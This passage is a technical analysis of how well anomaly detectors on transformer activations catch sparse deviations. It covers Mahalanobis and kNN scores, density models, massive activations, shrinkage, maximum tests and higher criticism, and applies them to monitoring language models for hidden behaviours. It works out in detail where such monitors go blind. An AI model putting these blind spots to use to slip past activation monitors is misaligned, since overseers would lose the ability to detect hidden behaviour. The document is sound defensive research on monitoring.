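In the running example, the true variance is 1 in every direction, but the estimated variances differ. Bai and Saranadasa (1996), in *Effect of High Dimension*, point out that when the dimension d is a fixed fraction y = d/N of the sample size N, the estimated variances along the principal directions spread from (1 − √y)² to (1 + √y)², however large d and N are. With ten trusted vectors per dimension, the largest estimated variance is 3.7 times the smallest. With two per dimension, the ratio is 34, and at y = 0.93, which one of their simulations uses, it is about 3,039.

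The Mahalanobis distance divides by these estimates. It therefore gives too much weight to directions in which the trusted sample happened to vary little. Let $w_i$ be the weight on direction i, the inverse of its estimated variance. For large d, limits that Bai and Saranadasa derive give

$$\text{mean of } w_i\to\frac{1}{1-y},\qquad \text{mean of } w_i^2\to\frac{1}{(1-y)^3}$$

A shift has no reason to favour the directions that the sample underestimated, so it receives the average weight and adds δ²/(1 − y) to the score. The standard deviation of the scores of new normal inputs depends on the squared weights and becomes √(2d/(1 − y)³). Dividing one by the other gives

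$$\frac{\delta^2/(1-y)}{\sqrt{2d/(1-y)^3}}=\frac{\delta^2}{\sqrt{2d}}\,\sqrt{1-\frac{d}{N}}$$

The required δ² therefore grows by a factor of 1/√(1 − d/N). With N = 2d, the average weight is 2 and the average squared weight is 8. The anomaly's contribution doubles, but the standard deviation of normal scores nearly triples, from 90.5 to 256. Catching half of the anomalies then requires a δ² of 211, up from 149. In a single coordinate, that is a shift of 14.5 standard deviations, up from 12.2.

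| Trusted vectors per dimension | N at d = 4,096 | Shift in one coordinate needed to catch half |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 4,506 | 22.2 |
| 1.5 | 6,144 | 16.1 |
| 2 | 8,192 | 14.5 |
| 5 | 20,480 | 12.9 |
| 10 | 40,960 | 12.5 |
| Unlimited | – | 12.2 |

Most of the loss is gone by five or ten vectors per dimension. This fits the plateau that Li and colleagues found at roughly 20 token vectors per dimension, where the formula gives a required δ² only 2.6% above the minimum. However, tokens from the same sentence are not independent, so 20 of them carry less information than the 20 independent vectors the formula assumes.

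Estimation also affects the threshold. The trusted vectors used to fit the covariance score about d on average, whereas new normal inputs average d/(1 − y). With ten vectors per dimension at d = 4,096, these averages are 4,096 and 4,551, a gap of more than four standard deviations. A threshold set on the fitting data at a nominal 5% FPR would then flag nearly every new input, so the threshold needs to be set on trusted inputs held back from the fit.

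#### The connection to Hotelling's test

Bai and Saranadasa derived the factor √(1 − y) for the two-sample version of Hotelling's test, which compares the means of two groups. They let the dimension and both groups grow in proportion, with y now the dimension divided by the total number of observations minus 2. If a share κ of the observations belongs to the first group, their formula for the power is

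$$\Phi\!\left(-\xi_\alpha+\sqrt{\frac{n(1-y)}{2y}}\;\kappa(1-\kappa)\,\delta^2\right)$$

where n is the total minus 2, $\xi_\alpha$ is 1.645 at a 5% FPR and δ² is the squared Mahalanobis distance between the true means. As y approaches 1, the power hardly increases with the size of the difference. They put the blame on the inaccurate covariance estimate, whose inverse has some enormous eigenvalues.

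Anomaly detection is the extreme case in which the second group contains one input. T² is then N/(N + 1) times the squared Mahalanobis distance of that input from the trusted mean. The theorem doesn't cover this case because it requires both groups to grow, but the inverse covariance matrix produces the same factor in both cases.

In the two-sample view, a detector could also catch smaller deviations by averaging m inputs that share the same shift. Averaging reduces the noise in every coordinate, which in effect multiplies δ² by m. At d = 4,096 with a known covariance, averaging six inputs that share a five-standard-deviation shift raises the detection rate from 9% to about 50%. A monitor could use this if it could group suspicious inputs, for example by user, and if the abnormality were the same each time.

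Bai and Saranadasa's remedy was to remove the inverse. Their test, like an earlier one by Dempster, uses the plain squared distance between the two group means. It works even when the dimension exceeds the sample size, and its power formula lacks the factor √(1 − y), which makes a large difference in a simulation at y = 0.93. But the formula still divides the squared difference by $\sqrt{2\,\mathrm{tr}(\Sigma^2)}$, where tr(Σ²) is the sum of the squared variances along the principal directions. When all variances are 1, this divisor is √(2d) again, so the swamping remains even though the estimation penalty is gone. The plain distance can also miss a deviation in a low-variance direction that the Mahalanobis distance would amplify, so Bai and Saranadasa limit their claim to reasonably regular covariance matrices.

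The other remedy is a better covariance estimate. *A Neighborhood-Assisted Hotelling's $T^2$ Test for High-Dimensional Means* (Li, Qiu and Li, 2017) replaces the inverse of the sample covariance with a regularised estimate and shows that, under certain conditions, the resulting test matches one that knows the true covariance. That ideal test is, also under certain conditions, the most powerful among tests that rescale the data by some power of the covariance matrix and then add up squares. For a detector of this type, the last row of the table is the best that more data or better estimation can achieve.

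### Nearest neighbours measure the same length

The kNN score looks like a different kind of detector because it compares an input with individual trusted points. In even noise, where all coordinates vary independently and equally, it measures almost the same thing. The squared distance from x to a trusted point t is

$$\lVert x-t\rVert^2=\lVert x\rVert^2+\lVert t\rVert^2-2\,x\cdot t$$

The first term is the same for every trusted point. Searching for near neighbours means searching for points where the other two terms are small, and with thousands of points to choose from, the best available value is about the same for every x. Angiulli derives an approximation for large d, which for coordinates with variance 1 and a Gaussian shape becomes

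$$r_k^2(x)\approx\lVert x\rVert^2+d+\Phi^{-1}\!\left(\tfrac{k}{n}\right)\sqrt{2d+4\lVert x\rVert^2}$$

where n is the number of trusted points. The last term changes so slowly with x that the squared kNN distance is close to the squared length of x plus a constant.

With d = 4,096, n = 10,000 and k = 50, a typical normal input lies 88.2 from its 50th neighbour, with a standard deviation of about 0.5 across inputs. The five-standard-deviation shift increases this distance by 0.14. This increase is as small relative to the spread as before, so the AUROC is again about 0.58. Using only the nearest neighbour does slightly worse, because the distance to it depends more on chance.

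More trusted data hardly helps. The nearest of 10,000 trusted points is typically about 87 away, and the nearest of a billion would still be about 85 away, because any trusted point is unlikely to match the input in thousands of independent coordinates at once. Almost all of the distance is noise in coordinates unrelated to the anomaly, which motivates nearest-neighbour methods that search only selected coordinates.

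The local outlier factor (LOF) in effect divides an input's distances to its neighbours by those neighbours' distances to their own neighbours, so it approaches 1 as distances concentrate. In a simulation with 1,000 uniformly distributed points and k = 50, Angiulli shows the whole range of LOF values approaching 1 as the dimension rises from 10 to 10,000.

Values close to 1 would be harmless if the anomalies still ranked first, but anomalies with a sparse deviation don't. In the Gaussian example, the shift raises the numerator by about 0.16%, which is less than the ordinary difference between two normal inputs. Comparing densities locally corrects for differences in how tight clusters are, but here the trusted data form a single even cloud, so there is nothing to correct.

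A detector can miss a sparse deviation even if it doesn't sum squared differences across coordinates. An isolation forest splits the data repeatedly at random values of randomly chosen coordinates, and treats a point as anomalous if few splits separate it from the rest. At 10,000 dimensions, Angiulli found that its score was almost independent of a point's distance from the mean. He used the standard settings of 100 trees, each built from 256 points. Such trees are about eight splits deep, so an input passes through roughly 800 splits in total. If only one of 4,096 coordinates has shifted, most forests will never test the input on that coordinate.

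### A better density model has the same blind spot

A density model, which estimates how probable each activation vector is under normal conditions, can miss a sparse deviation even when it fits normal inputs perfectly. In the running example, the Gaussian is the true distribution of normal inputs, so the model cannot be improved. Its negative log-likelihood is half the squared distance plus a constant, and the five-standard-deviation shift adds 12.5 to a score whose standard deviation is 45.

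A Gaussian mixture with well-separated clusters behaves like a single Gaussian within each cluster. The mixture removes variation between clusters, which can help if a single Gaussian would have to cover several of them, but the score within a cluster is still a sum of d terms. In experiments on language models, Li and colleagues found that neither Gaussian mixtures nor one-class support vector machines, which learn a boundary around the normal data, improved significantly on a single Gaussian with a full covariance matrix.

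The same experiments also show how ordinary variation enters a density score. In the lower layers, the scores correlated strongly with word rarity, so unusual but acceptable words looked anomalous. Each sentence's score was the sum of its token scores. At 15 tokens and 768 dimensions, that sum has 11,520 terms, and a single wrong word has to stand out against all of them.

They also tested sentences that are grammatical but implausible, such as one in which a customer serves a waitress. The Gaussian scores for these sentences were not elevated in any intermediate layer, although the models' final outputs distinguished them about as well as other kinds of anomaly. Swamping would produce this pattern if the implausibility affected only a few directions. The same pattern would appear if the models computed the implausibility only at the very end, and the experiment can't separate the two explanations.

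#### High density is not the same as typical

The density of a Gaussian is highest at its mean, but in high dimension normal inputs are almost never near the mean. At d = 4,096, their distance from it averages 64, with a standard deviation of 0.7, so they lie in a thin shell. This shell is an example of a typical set, the region that contains nearly all of the probability and where the log-density is close to its average.

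An input exactly at the mean would be very unusual, because its squared distance would be 45 standard deviations below the average for normal inputs. Yet a detector that flags low density would rank it as the most normal input possible. The detector would also rank a vector as more normal than a typical input if an abnormality halved every coordinate, even though this would leave the vector far inside the shell.

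Testing for typicality, which means flagging an input if its density is unusually low or unusually high, catches both of the cases just described but doesn't help with the sparse shift. A shift of five standard deviations in one coordinate increases a typical vector's distance to the mean only from 64.0 to 64.2, which is well within the shell. The two-sided test does slightly worse than the original because half of its false alarms are inputs too close to the mean. At a 5% FPR, it catches about 6% of these anomalies, compared with 9% for the original.

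#### Density depends on the coordinates

To see what a density score leaves out, compare it with the best possible detector for a known shift. By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a basic result in statistics, that detector divides the density of anomalous inputs by the density of normal ones. For a Gaussian with a known shift vector δ, the ratio is

$$\frac{p_{\text{anomalous}}(x)}{p_{\text{normal}}(x)}=\exp\!\left(\delta\cdot x-\tfrac{1}{2}\delta^2\right)$$

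This detector depends only on the coordinates that shifted. At a 5% false positive rate, it catches more than 99.9% of the five-standard-deviation anomalies for any dimension d, so the activation vector contains the information needed to detect them.

A density score uses only the denominator of this fraction. This is the right choice if the numerator is constant, meaning anomalies are equally likely to appear anywhere in the activation space. Nearly all such anomalies would be far from the trusted data in thousands of coordinates, so any global detector would find them. The assumption that anomalies are spread evenly fits sparse deviations very poorly, because they look normal in almost every coordinate.

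The assumption also depends on the coordinates in which we measure density. Suppose we replace each $x_i$ with $u_i=\Phi(x_i)$, the share of normal values below it. This loses no information because the change is reversible, and the shifted coordinate is now typically 0.9999997. But for normal inputs each $u_i$ is uniform between 0 and 1, so their joint density is 1 everywhere. A perfect density model in these coordinates gives every input the same score, and its AUROC is 0.5 for every kind of anomaly.

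A linear change of basis multiplies all densities by the same constant, so it cannot make a density score better or worse at finding anomalies. A nonlinear change can do either, even if the model fits the trusted data equally well. The quality of the fit therefore doesn't show which departures from normal to look for. To find a sparse deviation, the detector needs some assumption about which departures matter, but it may be enough to assume that only a few coordinates change, which is much weaker than knowing δ.

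## How does the variance of real transformer activations change the calculation?

In the running example, every direction had a variance of 1. The activations of trained transformers vary far more along some directions than others. This can make a sparse deviation easier or harder to detect, depending on whether the detector rescales the directions and which ones the anomaly shifts.

### Effective dimension

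Suppose normal activations are Gaussian, with variance $\lambda_i$ along the i-th principal direction. The squared Euclidean distance from the mean then averages $\sum_i\lambda_i$, with a standard deviation of $\sqrt{2\sum_i\lambda_i^2}$. The ratio of the two is the same as for distances between points, and the effective dimension is the number of equally varying directions that would give that ratio:

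$$d_{\mathrm{eff}}=\frac{\left(\sum_i\lambda_i\right)^2}{\sum_i\lambda_i^2}$$

It equals d when all variances are equal and 1 when the data lie on a line. *Off-Axis, On Purpose* (Oskin, 2026) uses the same quantity under its physics name, the participation ratio.

A low effective dimension means that a few directions supply most of the noise. This helps with anomalies that shift those directions and hurts with the rest. A shift of a standard deviations along direction j adds $a^2\lambda_j$ to the score, so catching half of such anomalies at a 5% FPR requires

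$$a^2\approx1.645\,\sqrt{\frac{2}{d_{\mathrm{eff}}}}\;\frac{\sum_i\lambda_i}{\lambda_j}$$

For a direction of average variance, this is $\sqrt{d/d_{\mathrm{eff}}}$ times the value for even noise. The factor 1.645 applies when the score is roughly Gaussian. When a few directions dominate the variance, the score is skewed and the required shift is somewhat larger.

The earlier example with $\lambda_i=1/i$ has an effective dimension of 48 at d = 4,096. Allowing for the skew, a shift must be about 20 standard deviations along the 100th direction, or 63 along the 1,000th, for Euclidean distance to detect it. Mahalanobis distance detects a shift of 12.2 standard deviations along any direction, so Euclidean distance is more sensitive only along roughly the first 37 directions.

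Oskin trained nine transformers with 12 layers and a width of 768. In the five that converged, the effective dimension fell to about ten in the middle layers and rose to seventy or more in the last layer. With an effective dimension of ten, a shift along a direction of average variance has to reach about 25 standard deviations to be detected, compared with 8.0 in noise of the same width with equal variance in every direction. *Latent Performance Profiling of Large Language Models* (Chakraborty, Sengupta and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar dip in the middle layers of all eight open models measured, which ranged from 0.5 to 14 billion parameters.

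#### Intrinsic dimension is a different quantity

Many papers instead estimate the data's local dimension from distances between neighbours. The popular TwoNN estimator compares the distances from each point to its two nearest neighbours. If the data have m dimensions, the second neighbour is more than μ times as far away as the first with probability $\mu^{-m}$ (Hadfield, 2026, *Patnaik-Pearson intrinsic dimension for internal representations of neural networks*). The second neighbour is at least 10% farther away than the first for about 15% of points when m = 20, but for fewer than one in 10,000 when m = 100.

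*Latent Semantic Manifolds in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that this estimate peaks at about 19 to 22 in six models with widths from 768 to 2,048. *Geometry of Decision Making in Language Models* (2025) reports 5 to 38 for widths up to 4,096. Such estimates may be too low, since Hadfield found that TwoNN underestimates the dimension of synthetic data of known dimension.

A 20-dimensional curved surface can extend along thousands of linear directions. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (2026) found that the vectors a single Llama layer adds to the residual stream cluster around 500 to 800 of the 4,096 dimensions. *Representation Measurements Under Function-Preserving Reparameterizations* (2026) notes that intrinsic dimension and rank-based measures quantify different properties and need not agree.

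A low intrinsic dimension helps the kNN score because extra trusted data then brings the neighbours closer. In 20 dimensions, a hundred times more data shortens the distance to the nearest neighbour by about a fifth. In the even-noise example, 100,000 times more data shortened it by only 2%. A low intrinsic dimension doesn't help the squared Mahalanobis distance in a comparable way, because the average of that distance depends on the width, not the intrinsic dimension, as long as every direction has some variance.

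### Massive activations

Much of the unevenness comes from massive activations, which are extremely large values in a few coordinates of a few tokens. According to *Deep Latents, Long Memory* (2026), the activation vectors of these tokens are ten to a hundred times as long as any others. The first token of every text sample is one of these tokens, and Qwen3-8B, an open model, sometimes has a second one later in the sample.

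*The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (2026) traces the large values to a few early feed-forward blocks (the parts of a layer that process each token separately). These blocks strongly amplify any token whose vector aligns with a particular direction. The residual stream is a running sum, so the values persist through the middle layers, where they make other tokens put much of their attention on the amplified token. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) finds that the amplified vector has almost the same direction and values across inputs.

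Rare, very long vectors that all point the same way produce a huge variance along that direction. Suppose 0.8% of tokens, about one in every 128-token passage, have vectors 100 times as long as the rest. The variance along their shared direction is then 0.008 × 0.992 × 100² ≈ 79 times the total variance of ordinary tokens, or almost 99% of the variance across all tokens.

Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, measured the first principal component's share of the variance in ten language models with 70 million to 70 billion parameters. In the middle layers, it was between 70% and 99.9%. Training creates this pattern. In Pythia-160M, a small open model, the share was 10% after the first layer, 93% after the fourth and 45% after the eleventh of twelve. In untrained copies, it stayed at about 4% to 5% throughout. *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys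 in LLMs* (2025) proves that massive activations necessarily concentrate the variance in this way, and confirms the link in models of up to 120 billion parameters.

Delisle and Tan also recomputed the principal components after leaving out some tokens, using passages of at most 128 tokens. The table gives the first component's share of the variance.

| Model | All tokens | Without the first position | Also without special tokens |
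|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 96.7% | 3.9% | 3.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 96.6% | 2.9% | 2.9% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 95.7% | 91.6% | 91.6% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 99.9% | 99.7% | 99.7% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 76.5% | 66.7% | 14.9% |

In Llama-3.1-8B, dropping the first token of each passage is enough to leave no direction with more than 2.9% of the variance, which puts the effective dimension between 35 and about 960. But this result depends on the marker that the tokenizer normally puts at the start of the text. Without it, the first component still held 91% of the variance after Delisle and Tan dropped the first token.

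Filtering tokens by activation length is more reliable when the massive tokens can occur anywhere. At an early layer of Qwen3-8B-Base, cutoffs at 5, 10 and 20 times the median length all removed the same 0.8% of tokens, and the first component's share of the variance fell from 99.7% to 2.9%.

Text length also matters because a longer passage contains more ordinary tokens for each massive one. In Pythia-160M, the first component held 88% of the variance in 128-token passages but 33% in packed contexts of 2,049 tokens. That 33% share limits the effective dimension to about 9. Context length may therefore explain why Oskin found an effective dimension near 10 in models with 2,048-token contexts, while the figure for GPT-2, which has the same width, is close to 1 on short passages.

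### What one dominant direction does to Euclidean distance

In Qwen-2.5-7B, which has a width of 3,584, the first principal component holds 99.87% of the variance. The other 3,583 directions share the remaining 0.13%, and the effective dimension is 1.003. If the activations were Gaussian, differences in Euclidean distance would depend almost entirely on the first component. To catch half of the anomalies at a 5% FPR, a shift would have to add about 3.4 times that component's variance to the squared distance. If the other 3,583 directions have equal variances, a shift along one of them would have to be about 3,050 times that direction's standard deviation. The same calculation for Llama-3.1-8B gives about 630.

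However, the variance along the first component comes almost entirely from a small group of tokens, so the distribution is far from Gaussian. This changes the result for a detector that scores single tokens and sets its threshold from the sorted scores of trusted tokens. Massive tokens make up 0.8% of the data, so at a 5% FPR they account for only 0.8 percentage points of the false positives, and the threshold still falls among the ordinary tokens. In even noise at d = 4,096, with massive tokens 100 times as long as the others, the required shift rises only from 12.2 to about 15 standard deviations, mostly because the massive tokens pull the mean away from the ordinary ones.

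The required shift does reach the thousands in three common designs:

- If the permitted FPR is below 0.8%, the threshold lies among the massive tokens. A typical token has a length of 64 standard deviations at this width, so an anomalous one must reach about 6,400 to score as high.
- If the detector scores a whole prompt by its most extreme token, the first token wins every time, and a deviation elsewhere has to exceed it.
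- If the threshold is the mean score plus 1.645 standard deviations, the massive tokens inflate both numbers, and the required shift is about 2,500.

Massive tokens affect the kNN score less. Those in the trusted data are near neighbours only of each other, so they don't affect the scores of ordinary tokens. A massive test token will also have similar tokens in the trusted data. But a 1% difference between two vectors of length 6,400 has length 64, the same as an ordinary vector, so massive tokens can still have the highest kNN scores.

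### Rescaling restores the full dimension

The Mahalanobis distance removes this dominance. In the example with 0.8% massive tokens, the dominant direction adds about 124 to a massive token's squared distance, which is only 1.4 standard deviations of the score at d = 4,096. The same direction adds less than 0.01 to the squared distance of a typical ordinary token.

However, thousands of directions that barely vary now each add as much noise as the others, as in the even-noise case. At Qwen-2.5-7B's width, the required shift is 11.8 standard deviations along any direction, which is far less than 3,050 but still large for a sparse deviation.

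Both scores are special cases of a weighted sum. Let $v_i$ be the weight on direction i after rescaling, and let $a_i$ be the anomaly's shift along it in standard deviations. The average rise in the score, relative to its normal variation, is

$$\frac{\sum_i v_i\,a_i^2}{\sqrt{2\sum_i v_i^2}}$$

The Mahalanobis distance sets every $v_i$ to 1, and Euclidean distance sets $v_i=\lambda_i$. The ratio is largest when the weights $v_i$ are proportional to $a_i^2$. Equal weights therefore work well if anomalies shift many directions by similar amounts, and poorly if they shift only a few.

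#### Where anomalies appeared in image classifiers

Kamoi and Kobayashi used a partial Mahalanobis distance to test in which principal components anomalies appear. This distance sets $v_i$ to 1 for a chosen range of components and to 0 for the others. They applied it to the 512 final features of a ResNet image classifier trained to sort small photographs into ten classes. The anomalies were photographs of house numbers. The first nine components explained about 70% of the variance within classes.

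| Score | AUROC |
|---|---|
| All 512 components | 0.9392 |
| Components 10–512 | 0.9405 |
| Components 1–9 | 0.8809 |
| Euclidean distance from the mean | 0.8933 |

Dropping the nine components with the most variance did not make the Mahalanobis distance worse at detection. A classifier, however, needed the first nine components of a separate decomposition, which did not subtract the class means. It reached 94.1% accuracy with those nine alone, as high as with all 512, but only 20.5% with the rest. Kamoi and Kobayashi concluded that the Mahalanobis distance works because of directions that the network hardly uses to tell its classes apart.

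The house numbers had a wider spread than normal images even along the low-variance components. A global score is best at detecting many small differences like these because it adds them up. If anomalies spread 20% more widely than normal inputs along each of 503 independent directions, the average squared distance would rise by 7 standard deviations, although the difference along any single direction would be hard to detect. The result is therefore evidence that Mahalanobis distance detects dense deviations well, but it is little evidence of how well it detects sparse ones. A change of dataset is more likely to cause a dense deviation than a single hidden behaviour in a language model is.

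Other experiments favour dropping the low-variance directions. Bolluyt and Comaniciu (2026), in *ReMaD*, kept only the leading directions that together explained 95% or 99% of the variance. They tested this on three CLIP models (image encoders trained on captioned pictures) and four sets of normal images. The reduced score beat both the full Mahalanobis distance and Euclidean distance in 22 of 24 comparisons. Its AUROC gains over the full Mahalanobis distance were between 0.017 and 0.078 when the normal images came from ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, but never much above 0.01 for the other three sets.

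Bolluyt and Comaniciu attribute the improvement to removing unused directions, because rescaling magnifies their near-zero variance into noise. If the variances were exact, though, an unused direction would add no more noise than any other. Errors in the estimated variances could make it add more, but ImageNet has more than a million training images and these models have at most 768 dimensions, so sampling error probably explains little of the gain on ImageNet. A simpler explanation is that many of the discarded directions contained noise and little information about the anomalies.

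The two studies, which used different networks and different anomalies, disagree about which end of the spectrum to discard. Trusted data alone is not enough to decide, because the variances of normal activations don't indicate where an anomaly will appear.

### Normalising the length first

The noise of √(2d) assumes that directions vary independently. If some activation vectors are longer overall than others, all d terms of the squared distance rise and fall together, and the noise no longer averages out. If lengths vary by 10% between normal inputs, on top of the Gaussian variation, the squared distance varies by about 20%. At d = 4,096, that is a standard deviation of about 820 instead of 90.5, and the shift needed in one coordinate rises from 12.2 to about 37.

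*Mahalanobis++* (Müller and Hein, 2025) found this problem in image classifiers. A Gaussian fit predicts nearly equal lengths for feature vectors of the same class, but in many models the lengths varied far more and had heavy tails. Long vectors received high anomaly scores whether or not they were anomalous, and anomalies with short vectors passed as normal. Some detectors missed plain black images, because images with little variation produce small activations.

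One remedy is to divide every vector by its length before estimating the means and covariance. Across 44 ImageNet models, this reduced the average share of anomalies missed at a 5% false-positive rate from 42.5% to 34.9%. For SwinV2-B, the share fell from 41.6% to 26.7%. Normalisation made detection worse for three models, two of which had been trained with a recipe that already gave their features well-behaved lengths.

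For language models, dividing by length would also limit the influence of massive tokens, since a vector 100 times as long as the others would end up the same length. The normalisation step at the end of Pythia-160M, which rescales each token's vector in a similar way, cuts the first component's share from 64% to 6%. However, the detector can then no longer detect an abnormality that changes only the vector's length.

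Length normalisation alone does not stop a few coordinates from dominating ordinary tokens. *Anisotropy Decides Cosine vs. Rank Metrics for Text Embeddings* (2026) reports that Timkey and van Schijndel showed in 2021 that a few "rogue dimensions" dominate cosine similarity, which already ignores length. They corrected this by standardising each coordinate. The Mahalanobis step in Müller and Hein's method likewise standardises the principal directions, so the order of the two steps matters, and length normalisation should come first.

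### Shrinking the covariance

When trusted inputs are few, shrinkage reduces the error in the estimated covariance by mixing it with an even one:

$$\Sigma_\rho=(1-\rho)\,\hat\Sigma+\rho\,m\,I$$

Here I is the identity matrix, m is the average variance across directions and ρ is between 0 and 1. Treating the estimated variances as exact, the weight on direction i becomes

$$v_i=\frac{\lambda_i}{(1-\rho)\lambda_i+\rho m}$$

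With ρ = 0, this is the Mahalanobis distance. With ρ = 1, it ranks inputs exactly as Euclidean distance does. The Ledoit–Wolf method chooses ρ from the data. *Detecting Hidden Chain-of-Thought in Large Language Models* (2026) used this method for a score built on six measurements, with only 150 rows for each covariance matrix. In one case the method chose ρ = 0.79, and the Euclidean and Mahalanobis versions of the result were almost identical, at −0.149 and −0.147.

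Better covariance estimates help when data are scarce. *Few-Shot Out of Domain Intent Detection with Covariance Corrected Mahalanobis Distance* (2026) tested detectors for user requests that a dialogue system was not built to handle. With only a few examples of each supported type of request, robust covariance estimators consistently beat the standard estimator.

Massive activations can make shrinkage counterproductive, because they determine the average variance m. In Qwen-2.5-7B, m is about 770 times the variance of an ordinary direction. Even with ρ = 0.1, the added term is about 77 times that variance, so $v_i$ is nearly proportional to $\lambda_i$ for the ordinary directions. Among those directions, the score behaves like Euclidean distance, and the ones with the least variance contribute little to it. Filtering out the massive tokens before computing m avoids this, but the detector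 then needs a separate rule for massive tokens at test time, because it has no trusted examples of them.

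## What can tests that look for a few extreme coordinates detect?

After rescaling, length normalisation or shrinkage, the detector still sums over every direction. A test for a few extreme coordinates instead treats one activation vector as d separate measurements and checks whether a few of them are abnormal. In the Gaussian even-noise example, this works far better than the sum on very sparse deviations but worse on the others.

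### The maximum test

The simplest such test scores an input by its most extreme coordinate:

$$M(x)=\max_i |x_i|$$

A normal coordinate stays between −t and t with probability 2Φ(t) − 1, so the false-positive rate at threshold t is

$$1-\big(2\Phi(t)-1\big)^d$$

At d = 4,096, a 5% false positive rate requires a threshold of t = 4.37. A given coordinate crosses that threshold by chance on about one in 80,000 normal inputs.

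An anomaly that shifts one coordinate by five standard deviations crosses the threshold with probability Φ(0.63), or 74%. Another coordinate may cross it by chance, which raises the detection rate to 75%. The squared Mahalanobis distance detects 9% of the same anomalies.

| d | Threshold at 5% FPR | Caught by the maximum | Caught by the squared Mahalanobis distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 2.95 | 98% | 91% |
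| 256 | 3.72 | 91% | 29% |
| 768 | 3.99 | 85% | 16% |
| 4,096 | 4.37 | 75% | 9% |
| 16,384 | 4.66 | 65% | 7% |

Irrelevant coordinates still weaken the maximum test, but only because having more coordinates makes an extreme value more likely by chance. The test's threshold grows roughly like √(2 log d), while the shift needed for the sum to detect an anomaly grows with the fourth root of d. At d = 4,096, catching half of the single-coordinate anomalies requires a shift of 4.3 standard deviations with the maximum test and 12.2 with the sum. At d = 16,384, the required shifts are 4.6 and 17.3.

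### Where the sum overtakes the maximum

At d = 4,096, the sum-of-squares test detects half of all anomalies with δ² = 149, regardless of how many coordinates share that total. The maximum test's detection rate depends heavily on how the total is divided among the coordinates.

| Coordinates shifted | Shift in each | Caught by the maximum | Caught by the sum of squares |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12.2 | nearly 100% | 50% |
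| 8 | 4.3 | 99% | 50% |
| 16 | 3.1 | 80% | 50% |
| 32 | 2.2 | 39% | 50% |
| 64 | 1.5 | 18% | 50% |
| 4,096 | 0.19 | 7% | 50% |

Each shifted coordinate has its own noise, and so a separate chance of crossing the threshold of 4.37. With a shift of 3.1 standard deviations, that chance is about 9%, so at least one of 16 shifted coordinates usually crosses. Spreading the same δ² over 32 coordinates doubles the number of chances but cuts each one to about 1.4%, because the tail of a Gaussian falls steeply. The two tests are equally likely to detect the deviation at about 26 coordinates, each shifted by 2.4 standard deviations.

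A detector can run both tests and flag an input if either test does, with each held to a 2.5% FPR so that the total stays within 5%. It then catches the single five-standard-deviation shift about 70% of the time instead of 75%, and a deviation with δ² = 149 spread over all coordinates about 40% of the time instead of 50%. These losses seem modest for a detector that covers both ends of the table, but the combination isn't especially good at detecting deviations in the middle, where a few dozen coordinates each move by an unremarkable amount.

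### Higher criticism

Higher criticism is a test for that middle range. It looks for a surplus of moderately extreme values, even if none is striking alone. Donoho and Jin trace the idea to a story in the statistician John Tukey's 1976 class notes. A young psychologist is proud that 11 of 250 tests are significant at the 5% level, but a senior colleague points out that chance alone would produce 12.5 on average.

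Tukey proposed standardising the difference between the observed and expected counts of significant results at the 5% level. Donoho and Jin do this at every significance level and keep the largest value. The steps for an activation vector are as follows.

1. Convert each coordinate into a p-value, as in Fisher's method.
2. Sort the p-values from smallest to largest: $p_{(1)}\le p_{(2)}\le\dots\le p_{(d)}$.
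3. At each rank i, compare i/d, the share of coordinates with p-values no larger than $p_{(i)}$, with the share that chance would produce, which is $p_{(i)}$ itself.
4. Divide the difference by its standard deviation, and take the largest value over the smaller p-values, for example the lower half:

$$\mathrm{HC}^*=\max_{1\le i\le d/2}\frac{\sqrt d\,\big(i/d-p_{(i)}\big)}{\sqrt{p_{(i)}(1-p_{(i)})}}$$

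With 4,096 coordinates, about 41 p-values fall below 0.01 by chance, with a standard deviation of 6.4. An input with 60 is 3.0 standard deviations above the expected count, so its score at that level is 3.0. About 4 fall below 0.001 by chance, so an input with 12 scores 3.9 there, and the test keeps the larger score. Because the test tries every level, it can be run without specifying in advance how many coordinates have shifted or by how much.

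In normal data, the first term of the maximum, which uses the smallest p-value, exceeds 10 for about 1% of inputs because its denominator is sometimes tiny. Donoho and Jin therefore recommend a variant, HC⁺, that skips all p-values below 1/d. They found this valuable at moderate sample sizes, but it makes the test less sensitive to a few extreme coordinates. If a single coordinate shifts by 12 standard deviations, HC⁺ skips its p-value, and the coordinate only adds one to the counts at the remaining levels. A detector that uses HC⁺ should therefore also run the maximum test.

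### The detection boundary

Donoho and Jin describe a deviation by its sparsity β and its strength r. In their model above, about $d^{1-\beta}$ coordinates shift, each by $\mu=\sqrt{2r\log d}$. At r = 1, each shift is roughly the size of the largest value among d normal coordinates. At d = 4,096, β = 1/2 means 64 shifted coordinates and β = 3/4 means 8.

To see which deviations are detectable, place a cut-off at $\sqrt{2q\log d}$, with q between r and 1, and count the coordinates above it. Leaving aside factors that grow only like powers of log d, normal coordinates contribute about $d^{1-q}$ to the count, with a standard deviation of $d^{(1-q)/2}$. The shifted ones contribute about $d^{1-\beta-(\sqrt q-\sqrt r)^2}$. The surplus, measured in standard deviations, is therefore

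$$d^{\,(1+q)/2-\beta-(\sqrt q-\sqrt r)^2}$$

The exponent is largest when √q = 2√r, which puts the cut-off at twice the size of the shift. Only a small fraction of the shifted coordinates exceed this cut-off, but an even smaller fraction of the normal ones do. The exponent is then r − (β − 1/2), so the surplus grows with d if r exceeds β − 1/2.

For r above 1/4, twice the shift lies beyond the largest value that normal coordinates usually reach, and there is nothing to gain by going further out. The best choice is then q = 1, and the exponent becomes (1 − β) − (1 − √r)². Together the two cases give the detection boundary:

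$$\rho^*(\beta)=\begin{cases}\beta-\tfrac12, & \tfrac12<\beta\le\tfrac34\\[2pt] \big(1-\sqrt{1-\beta}\big)^2, & \tfrac34<\beta<1\end{cases}$$

If r is above the boundary, higher criticism separates anomalous from normal data perfectly as d grows. If r is below it, no test does better in the limit than flagging inputs at random. Even for the likelihood ratio test, which uses the exact values of β and r, the sum of the false-positive rate and the miss rate tends to 1.

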